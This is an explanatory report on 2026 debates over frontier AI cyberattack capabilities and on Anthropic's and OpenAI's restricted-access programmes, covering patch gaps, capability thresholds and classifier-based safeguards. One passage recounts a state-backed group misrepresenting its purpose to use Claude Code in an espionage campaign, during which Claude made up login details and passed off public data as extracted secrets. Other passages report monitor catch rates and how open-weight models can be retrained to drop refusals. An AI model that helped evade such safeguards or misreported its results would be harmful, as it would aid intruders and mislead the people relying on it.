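# Urgent warnings about AI and cyberattacks, and how they shaped who may use the models and what the models refuse

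## The urgency argument and the terms it uses

In 2026 AI developers, governments and security specialists warned that AI models had become skilled enough at breaking into computer systems to upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that defenders had only months to prepare. A handful of companies build the most capable models, known as frontier models, and can choose who uses them first. The urgency argument is that criminals and hostile states will later have models of similar skill, so developers and governments must decide now, while defenders have a head start, who may use the models and which requests the models should refuse.

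Two American companies set out the argument at length. In April, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would give a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations but not to the general public. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), ends its introduction with "we need to act now". In August, Greg Brockman made the same case for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in *The Defender's Window*, an essay titled after OpenAI's name for the head start. Companies and governments used the argument to justify restricted releases, programmes for vetted users, stricter refusals and government orders. Whether the argument holds depends largely on how fast people repair software, which takes longer than readers might expect.

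### A flaw, a fix and a restart

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. For example, a mistake in a web browser's code might let a specially built web page run a program on the visitor's computer. That page is an exploit, a working method or program that turns a vulnerability into unauthorised access or damage. While the browser's makers do not know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to repair it. When they find out, they write and publish a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.

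In practice, people use "zero-day" more loosely than this. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, lists several competing meanings. An exploit may qualify because it appears before the maker knows of the flaw, before a fix exists, or before the public knows. Two counts of zero-days may therefore include different things.

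A browser patch protects nobody at the moment it is published. The laptop has to download it, and the old code keeps running until the user restarts the browser. Someone with thirty tabs open may put off the restart for two weeks, and the browser stays vulnerable all that time even though the patch is already on the disk. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), which gives organisations advice on behalf of the US standards institute NIST, includes a separate step for confirming that the patch is installed and has taken effect.

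Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the period in which a flaw is public but some devices still lack the fix the "patch gap". The team, which works at Anthropic, chose the Firefox browser as close to the best case for defenders, since it updates itself. Even there, a median of 19 days passed between a fix's appearance in the public source code and its release to users. With Microsoft's automatic update service for Windows, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices, and the forced restart comes on day 11. Such delays were tolerable because attackers needed weeks of specialist work to turn a patch into an exploit, but in the team's tests Mythos Preview did this in hours.

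Large organisations are often much slower to patch, and Souppaya and Scarfone list several reasons other than negligence. The maker may have stopped supporting the product, so no patch will come. A system may be available for maintenance only during a scheduled outage. Software changes to safety-critical equipment may need testing and certification first. Testing a patch leaves the flaw open for longer, but skipping the test can break a working system. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

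### Who controls a model, and who gets an answer

A trained AI model is a set of files of numbers called weights. Most frontier developers keep those files on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor how customers use the model and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall it, see what people do with it, or stop a user from retraining it to drop its refusals. The arrival of a capable open-weight model is therefore the usual marker for when attackers have caught up. The capability lag is the time between a frontier model first showing an ability and attackers catching up.

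When a model stays on the developer's servers, the difficulty is telling users apart. A hospital engineer with three hundred warnings from a scanning tool wants to know which of the flaws an intruder could really use, and so does an intruder who has found the hospital's systems. A request like this is called dual-use because it serves defence and attack equally, and its wording may give no clue to who sent it. Developers also can't easily build a model that has only the defensive half of the skill. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to write exploits. The ability came with general improvement in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching.

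Developers have two main ways of withholding an answer. In a refusal, the model declines because the developer trained it to decline requests of that kind. A classifier is a separate automated system that screens requests or answers and can block them regardless of what the model would have done. The two may look alike to the user, but a developer can switch off a classifier for some customers but not others without changing the model. Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals, which it expanded in October 2026, works partly in this way by offering them "reduced blocking classifiers".

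Default safeguards are the refusals and blocks that apply to everyone without special approval. Trusted access is a programme that gives verified users capabilities or answers withheld from others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power in the security industry, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

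### Five claims

The urgency argument is easier to test in pieces. It consists of four claims about the world and a conclusion about what to do:

1. Frontier models now find and exploit software flaws at close to expert level.
2. Attackers will have the same ability after a lag.
3. Defenders can have it sooner.
4. Defenders can find flaws, fix them and install the fixes within that lag.
5. Decisions about access therefore cannot wait.

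Anthropic's April announcement makes nearly all of this argument. It describes models that can surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, predicts that the ability will soon spread to less careful people, and offers Anthropic's partners early use. It is less confident about repair, saying that the work of defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", while AI capabilities are likely to advance substantially within months.

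Good evidence of near-expert skill would be a record of finding previously unknown flaws in software that experts had already searched hard, with the software's maintainers confirming them. Carlini and colleagues switched to unknown flaws because a model that "finds" a known one may only be reproducing it from its training data. The claim of near-expert skill would weaken if the successes came only from simplified test environments, or if most of the flaws turned out to be useless to an intruder. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker with a working exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and escape detection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds more generally that a new capability shifts the balance only if real-world barriers to exploitation allow it. Studies are also hard to compare because, according to the National Academies'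 *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the field has no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend.

The claim that attackers will catch up with frontier models after a lag should be testable by comparing when a frontier model and an open-weight model first pass the same test. Published estimates of the lag range from "a few months", in Brockman's essay, to about eight months. If the lag is actually several years, there is no need to hurry. If attackers have already caught up, by stealing a model or training their own on a frontier model's answers, defenders have lost their head start and hurrying won't restore it. Attackers also may not need frontier models at all. NCSC New Zealand, the country's cybersecurity agency, saw intruders in the past year still targeting a flaw catalogued in 2018.

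Defenders have the ability sooner only if unauthorised users stay out and the right defenders get in. A leak or a membership list that left out the organisations most at risk would count against the claim. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that Anthropic's launch partners included 12 major technology firms and that OpenAI's programme also took in vetted companies and independent professionals. Federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appeared less involved in either programme. A water utility can still benefit indirectly through safer products from a large supplier, but only if it installs the updates.

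The claim about repair is the weakest of the five. It needs evidence of how many flaws are fixed on the machines that had them, and how fast, rather than counts of flaws found. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. That figure is early, and it is low partly because Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming volunteers. The wider record is not encouraging, though. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises an annual study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. The study found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to be using, down from 38% a year earlier, though these are surely the ones to fix first. Those data predate the surge in AI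 bug-finding.

There is a structural reason to expect the gap to persist. The National Academies' experts observe that an attacker's tasks can easily be reduced to fewer steps and less time, while monitoring, coordinating teams and maintaining live systems cannot. They expect attackers to benefit more in the near term. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about the short term in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, when the models were far weaker. Britain's cybersecurity agency has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates that will all need installing, Computer Weekly reported. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws much more than the installation of updates, the backlog of updates will grow at first.

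The conclusion that decisions cannot wait requires a premise beyond the other four claims, that deciding late is worse than deciding wrongly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers a version of this premise. It argues that policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is much worse than building evaluation infrastructure too early. This is a persuasive argument for building tests, since a premature test wastes only some money. It is weaker for restrictions and releases, because a premature restriction may keep a useful tool from the people repairing software, and a premature open-weight release is permanent. Harm demonstrably caused by a few weeks' delay would support the conclusion, while hasty decisions that did damage or had to be reversed would count against it.

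### How the rate of repair changes the answer

An example with made-up numbers shows how the lag before attackers catch up interacts with the speed of repair. Suppose defenders know of 1,000 serious flaws, and each month they fix 100 of them and install the fixes everywhere. If attackers catch up after six months, 400 flaws remain open. If they catch up after eight months, 200 remain. If defenders instead fix 200 a month, they close all 1,000 in five months, before attackers catch up in either case.

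In general, the number still open when attackers catch up is the starting number minus the product of the monthly rate and the lag in months, or zero if that result is negative.

| Flaws fixed and installed per month | Still open after a six-month lag | Still open after an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 700 | 600 |
| 100 | 400 | 200 |
| 125 | 250 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of repair therefore matters as much as the length of the lag. At 50 repairs a month, two extra months hardly help, and finishing the repairs would take a lag of 20 months. Most public argument in 2026 was about the length of the lag rather than the rate of repair.

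The real situation is more complicated, mostly to the defenders' disadvantage. New flaws keep turning up, because programmers write new code and better models find flaws that earlier ones missed. If 60 new flaws turn up each month while defenders close 100, the backlog shrinks by only 40. Flaws also differ in importance, and an intruder may need just one, so cutting the number of open flaws from 400 to 200 does not necessarily halve the danger. In the defenders' favour, attackers will not find every open flaw on the day they gain the ability to look, and a sensible defender closes the worst ones first.

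### The same premises, two policies

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared most of these premises but disagreed about who should have access to the models. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its launch partners and about 40 other organisations. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) was subtitled an action plan for "democratizing AI-powered cyber defense".

Neither company was being inconsistent. Someone who accepts that a model works at near-expert level, and that attackers lack an equal, can reasonably conclude that releasing it widely would eliminate the lag before attackers gain the same ability. Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument, warning that attackers could gain in the short term "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models". Someone else can accept the same facts but focus on the repair backlog. If attackers will have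 the ability within months regardless, keeping the model from defenders reduces how much they can repair. Jaya Baloo of the security company AISLE, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, argues that limits on access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else.

In a made-up example with 1,000 flaws, wide distribution gives a six-month lag and 100 repairs a month, which leaves 400 flaws open. A restriction that stretches the lag to eight months makes things worse if it keeps the model from so many defenders that repairs fall to 50 a month, because 600 flaws then stay open. If repairs fall only to 90 a month, 280 stay open and the restriction helps. The break-even point is 75 a month. The dispute is therefore about how much time a restriction adds and how much repair work it prevents, and nobody had measured either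 well. The National Academies' experts thought that controlling access could gain some time but was unlikely to be comprehensive or to last, because capable models spread by several routes.

A developer can also combine the two policies by giving everyone a model with strong default safeguards and giving verified users a version with fewer. The difficulty then lies in deciding whom to verify and how quickly.

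### Adaptation buffers and differential access

These policies draw on two ideas from before 2026. The policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the "adaptation buffer" in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was arguing against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

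Toner agreed that such misuse was a serious danger but thought the remedy would fail. A policy aimed at the frontier only has to cover a few large computing clusters, because training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, and any fixed level becomes cheaper to reproduce over time. It may take a world-class cluster at first and a good laptop a couple of years later, so controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. Toner compared this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

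She proposed instead using the limited time before an ability spreads to strengthen society against it. In cybersecurity, that could mean training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive products, and planning how to recover from a large attack. Much of this involves no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more work on adaptation to complement measures that change what AI systems can do.

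People now usually measure an adaptation buffer from the first demonstration of a dangerous capability to its wide availability. Toner's version can begin earlier, as soon as there is a clear forecast that the capability is coming. She therefore wrote that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release for a while, and researchers could lengthen it by getting better at forecasting. She acknowledged that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or that infrastructure operators might be unable to change their practices in time. If several threats arrived within a few years, she wrote, she would not much like our chances.

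The policy analysts Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon coined "differential access" in a May 2025 report. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) defines it as a strategy to tilt the balance towards defence by shaping access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities. The "differential" is the gap in capability between defenders and attackers, which the strategy aims to make as large as possible. This involves both holding models back from attackers and getting useful tools to defenders who would not obtain them on their own. The 2025 report had proposed a small coalition of AI developers and firms central to the software supply chain to find and fix flaws, an idea close to what Anthropic launched in April 2026.

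By June 2026 Ee and Kraprayoon thought that both companies had taken up the first half and neglected the second. Giving a hospital or a port authority an account with a powerful model does little if nobody there has time to act on what it finds. They wanted governments to choose which defenders to help first, pay for tools that fit those defenders' systems, and send engineers to install them. They added that the buffer itself delays the benefits of new models, makes developers' claims harder for outsiders to check, and divides those who have the best AI from those who do not. If a society accepts these drawbacks to lengthen the lag but does not repair flaws any faster, most of its flaws may still be open when the buffer ends.

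## 2019 to March 2026: early warnings and the first access programme

Seven years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI withheld a model because it might be dangerous. The concern was fake text rather than hacking, but critics still cite the episode when a developer warns about its own product.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, and mass-producing abuse, spam and phishing messages that trick readers into giving away passwords. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code, and published a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size.

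OpenAI acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations would publish such a model at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. This is an early form of the argument for a head start, although the extra time was for discussion and study, since no software patch can protect people from fake text. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

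In May the company switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while selected partners studied the largest. It released the full model in November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. One group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Holding back the full model gave little protection and kept its capabilities from the public for nine months at most. Readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and other developers had released larger language models since August.

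The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, traces a routine of "scare, hype, release" to GPT-2. He points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, later moved to Anthropic. The precedent is a good reason to ask for evidence when a developer warns about its own product, because such warnings attract publicity, but it is weak evidence about whether a later warning is true. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* notes that in 2026 Anthropic could point to flaws in widely used software, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had only samples of text and a list of worries.

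In the meantime, developers mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them rather than withholding them. To do this, they needed a way to decide how extensive each model's safeguards should be.

### The High and Critical thresholds

Several developers responded with safety frameworks, documents that set out in advance which abilities will trigger which precautions. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, and Anthropic and Meta wrote their own. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force when the company launched its access programme, staff first work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. They then choose the level of ability at which such harm becomes a real prospect and test whether new models reach it. An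 internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

For cybersecurity there are two levels:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Secure the model during development; have safeguards against misuse before outside release; have safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal use; contribute to better defensive policies and tools |
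| Critical | Find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal | Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

A model at High would make familiar attacks cheaper and more numerous, while one at Critical could produce unprecedented attacks. The duty to halt is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending the halt. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for its upcoming model Astra.

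*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and objects to its emphasis on automation. AI might make human attackers far more productive well before it automates their work, and a company watching for automation could miss that. The thresholds also cover only what a model can do, not how soon a rival will match it, so a High rating doesn't set a deadline.

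In the same document, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like cybersecurity. Less than ten months later, the company could no longer make that claim.

### The warnings of 2025

For much of 2025 there was little evidence of real attacks. Guo and colleagues, who expected attackers to benefit first, surveyed the stages of attack and defence and rated AI's effect on each, from none to large-scale use. Criminals were already using AI widely to deceive people, but most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research. Defenders were using AI to test software and detect intruders, but hardly at all for repair. The team found no work on using AI to install fixes, which took hospitals an average of 471 days.

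The survey bases its forecast on the usefulness of defensive tools to attackers, the asymmetry between the two sides, and economics. The point about tools extends the dual-use problem from single requests to whole products, because a program that finds flaws for a software maker will also find them for an intruder. Guo and colleagues thought defenders could eventually gain the advantage, and recommended giving them early access to help bring this about.

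Later evidence supports that recommendation more than the pessimistic forecast. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines the large American technology firms that received Mythos Preview early. They more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. Much of that fall occurred because the total grew while the number exploited stayed the same, but there was no sign that the extra disclosures had helped attackers. These firms are among the best-equipped defenders in the world, so the result may not apply to a hospital that takes 471 days to install a fix.

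In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic reported that AI-driven cyberattacks were happening outside the laboratory. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

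The account comes entirely from Anthropic, which also sells Claude for defence. A day after publishing it, the company corrected the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several a second. During the attack, Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as a secret it had extracted, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

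Even so, the case poses a problem for the urgency argument. The attackers misrepresented their purpose and used a frontier developer's own product, so they did not have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Defenders' head start therefore depended on how quickly Anthropic could spot such customers and close their accounts. Anthropic closed these attackers' accounts over the ten days after it noticed them. It warned that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had dropped substantially and would keep dropping, and it urged security teams to try AI for defence, but it gave no date by which they had to be ready.

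OpenAI's warning in December relied on scores from capture-the-flag challenges, in which competitors break into specially prepared systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. That is a steep rise in three months, but GPT-5 is a general-purpose model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is specialised in programming. The challenges also test separate skills on prepared problems rather than a whole attack on a real network.

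OpenAI rated its November model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below High, but predicted in the model's safety report that other models would cross the threshold "in the near future". In December the company began planning as though each new model might reach High, and promised a trusted access programme "soon". It also described High more broadly than the framework does, including a model that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions.

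### Trusted Access for Cyber

The prediction came true, or nearly so, in less than three months. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, makes a weaker claim. It says the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

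GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. Its clearest gain was on simulated networks, where it completed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Its contest results did not improve, and its score on known flaws in web applications rose only from 87% to 90%. OpenAI regarded passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient, partly because nobody was defending the simulated networks. In a test by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, the model had to plan and carry out multi-stage operations under realistic constraints, and it solved none of them. OpenAI acted before the evidence was conclusive.

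Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched the same day, had several levels. Logged-in users had the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, under monitoring, but those who often used them for high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep access. A business could request access for a whole team through its OpenAI representative, according to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for users of its programming tools. Researchers who needed a more capable or more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only tier (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The company also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work and delayed full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

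The programme covered work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), searching for and exploiting vulnerabilities, and taking malicious software apart to study it. Stealing data, creating or deploying malicious software, and destructive or unauthorised testing stayed prohibited even for trusted users. Anyone who kept asking for help with harmful actions could lose access.

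To enforce these rules, OpenAI ran a fast classifier that picked out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model that judged how risky they were. The system could send risky requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI also counted strikes against each account and had experts review some cases. It set the monitor to catch as much as possible and accepted many false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 89% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were ones it should have. Everyday traffic is easier to sort, but the figures show why OpenAI expected to flag valuable defensive work and wanted an exemption ready on the first day.

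An identity check makes a user easier to trace and ban, but it does not show that they have permission to test a particular system. OpenAI acknowledged that a malicious user might pass the vetting or return under another name after a ban.

Within days, the launch led to a dispute about the other half of the High obligations, the safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it needed these safeguards only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods. Both readings have some support in the text, because the list of required safeguards doesn't include that condition but the description of the risk they address does. OpenAI's position was still awkward,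 because it had admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. Thresholds are supposed to settle such questions before a launch, but OpenAI was still interpreting its own rule when it first applied.

At this stage OpenAI called for urgent action but gave little sense of a deadline. It thought it "very important" for the world to adopt these abilities quickly, and expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available "soon". It did not estimate how many months away that was or say that time to act was running out. In December it had called its work on defence a "sustained, long-term investment". The February programme was a pilot that OpenAI hoped very few users would need to join. But by April the company was adding further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

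## April to June 2026: Anthropic restricts access, OpenAI widens it

The public learned about Mythos by accident. In late March 2026, Anthropic left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. One was a draft announcement of Mythos, which Anthropic described as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". In the draft, Anthropic predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and planned to give some organisations early access as a head start. The company blamed the leak on human error in setting up its publishing software.

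Anthropic had therefore written down its case for a head start before there was any public alarm about the model. It also had reasons besides danger to limit the release. The draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, said at the time that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called the model's skill at building exploits "one of our primary motivations" for the restriction.

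### Why Anthropic thought it had to act at once

Anthropic called for immediate action because securing the world's software might take years, while rivals would soon have similar models. If the repairs take years and rivals need only months, the work can't be finished in time, which is a good reason to fix the most widely used software first. The argument does less to settle how many people should have the model during the repairs.

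Graham told Axios that other companies would release comparable models in 6 to 18 months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer he thought open-weight models would need "something like six months" to catch up at finding bugs (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Both figures are expert guesses. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) narrowed the company's range to 6 to 12 months. Counted from the day of each forecast, the April range ran from October 2026 to October 2027, and the June range from December 2026 to June 2027.

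In a technical assessment published on the same day as the April announcement, Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to win in the long run. They compared language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software many random inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but software maintainers now depend on them. Defenders can also use a model to remove bugs before they release the code. But the team expected a "fraught" transition, in which attackers might gain more than defenders until such habits became normal.

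The comparison with fuzzers supports the long-run forecast better than it supports the restriction. Defenders benefited from fuzzers even though anyone could download the leading ones and no chosen group got them first. But a fuzzer only finds crashes, and Anthropic worried most about a model that could turn flaws into complete attacks. Carlini and colleagues also pointed to cryptographers, who began replacing their standards long before anyone could break the old ones. That is a good precedent for starting early but not for deciding within weeks, because the cryptographers who began preparing for quantum computers in 2016 expected to have more than a decade.

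### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, which run much of the world's cloud computing; the device and chip makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations could scan their own code and open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

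The participants shared up to $100 million in usage credits. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, so the full credits would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they gave the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations, with $2.5 million going to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Participants could spend credits on writing patches as well as finding flaws, but the credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations to the people who would have to handle many of the reports.

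Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It wanted ordinary users to have models of that class eventually, and intended to test new safeguards first on a less dangerous model from its Opus line. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, what it had learned and any repairs it could disclose.

### What the progress report showed

Anthropic published an "initial update" on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days. By then Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company gave few details of the partners' work, but it published figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

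| Open-source flaws of high or critical severity | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked ones at the maintainers' request | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws people checked were real, a good result for an automated search. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons: the 90 days maintainers customarily get before a flaw becomes public had not run out, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the reports were reaching "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

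By early September, the 90-day window had passed for every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Yet the company's public ledger listed only 202 findings of any severity as fixed, about 8% of those it had sent to maintainers, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). This suggests that the 90-day window was not the main reason so few flaws had been fixed. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, could not reconcile the ledger with Anthropic's own dashboard, which gave a higher total of 421. That would still be only about a sixth of the findings maintainers had received, although some had been reported recently.

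In November VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. That rate of under 1% makes maintainers look slower than they were, because most of the findings had never reached them. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that the count also leaves out any flaws Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. The large American firms that *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* examined kept fixing reported flaws as quickly as before, so the partners probably coped much better than the volunteer maintainers.

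Repairs also went faster when companies fixed their own code. Anthropic reported that business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a scanning tool that ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7. The company did not say how serious the flaws were, so the number is hard to compare with the 75. Still, having staff with the authority to change the code seems to have mattered at least as much as having the restricted model.

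Anthropic did not describe the May update as the report it had promised. A critic writing in flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised readers in June to put off decisions until that report arrived on 6 July. Anthropic then left its ledger unchanged until early September, Garrity found. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was saying "trust us" instead of releasing details. Anthropic had good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. It did publish digital fingerprints of some of its reports so it could later prove it had held them in April, though Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a fingerprint proves nothing about a file's contents.

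### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded within a week. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on 14 April, it announced that it was extending Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model that refused less security work and could analyse a program without its source code. OpenAI shared Anthropic's view that capabilities were rising fast and that attackers would use them, but it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

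OpenAI's alternative to choosing partners by hand was to set criteria, check applicants' identities and other evidence of trustworthiness, and automate more of the process over time. A small staff can't judge thousands of applicants one by one, and a company that chooses by hand will tend to choose partners it has heard of. OpenAI also argued that the danger depends on who uses a model and for what, as well as on how capable it is. By this reasoning, a verified engineer may be a good candidate for access even at a small, unknown firm.

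The companies disagreed more deeply about safeguards. OpenAI considered its existing safeguards good enough to release its current models broadly, and expected versions of them to be enough for the more powerful models it was about to launch. If that was right, it could give many people access without helping attackers much. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. If so, attackers could misuse the ordinary version of a model, and every broad release would shorten the defenders' head start, however carefully the company verified its trusted users.

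OpenAI explained the policy at greater length in its action plan of 29 April, calling its approach "controlled acceleration". It began by rejecting the idea of limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners", a clear reference to Glasswing, though the plan does not name it. OpenAI argued that the United States and its allies had "a limited window of time", that attackers would not wait, and that restricting defenders would waste the lead. It also noted that criminals could do real harm with mediocre models because so many organisations run old or unpatched systems. That is a fair reason to equip more defenders, but it also makes exclusive access to the best model a smaller advantage than either company implied.

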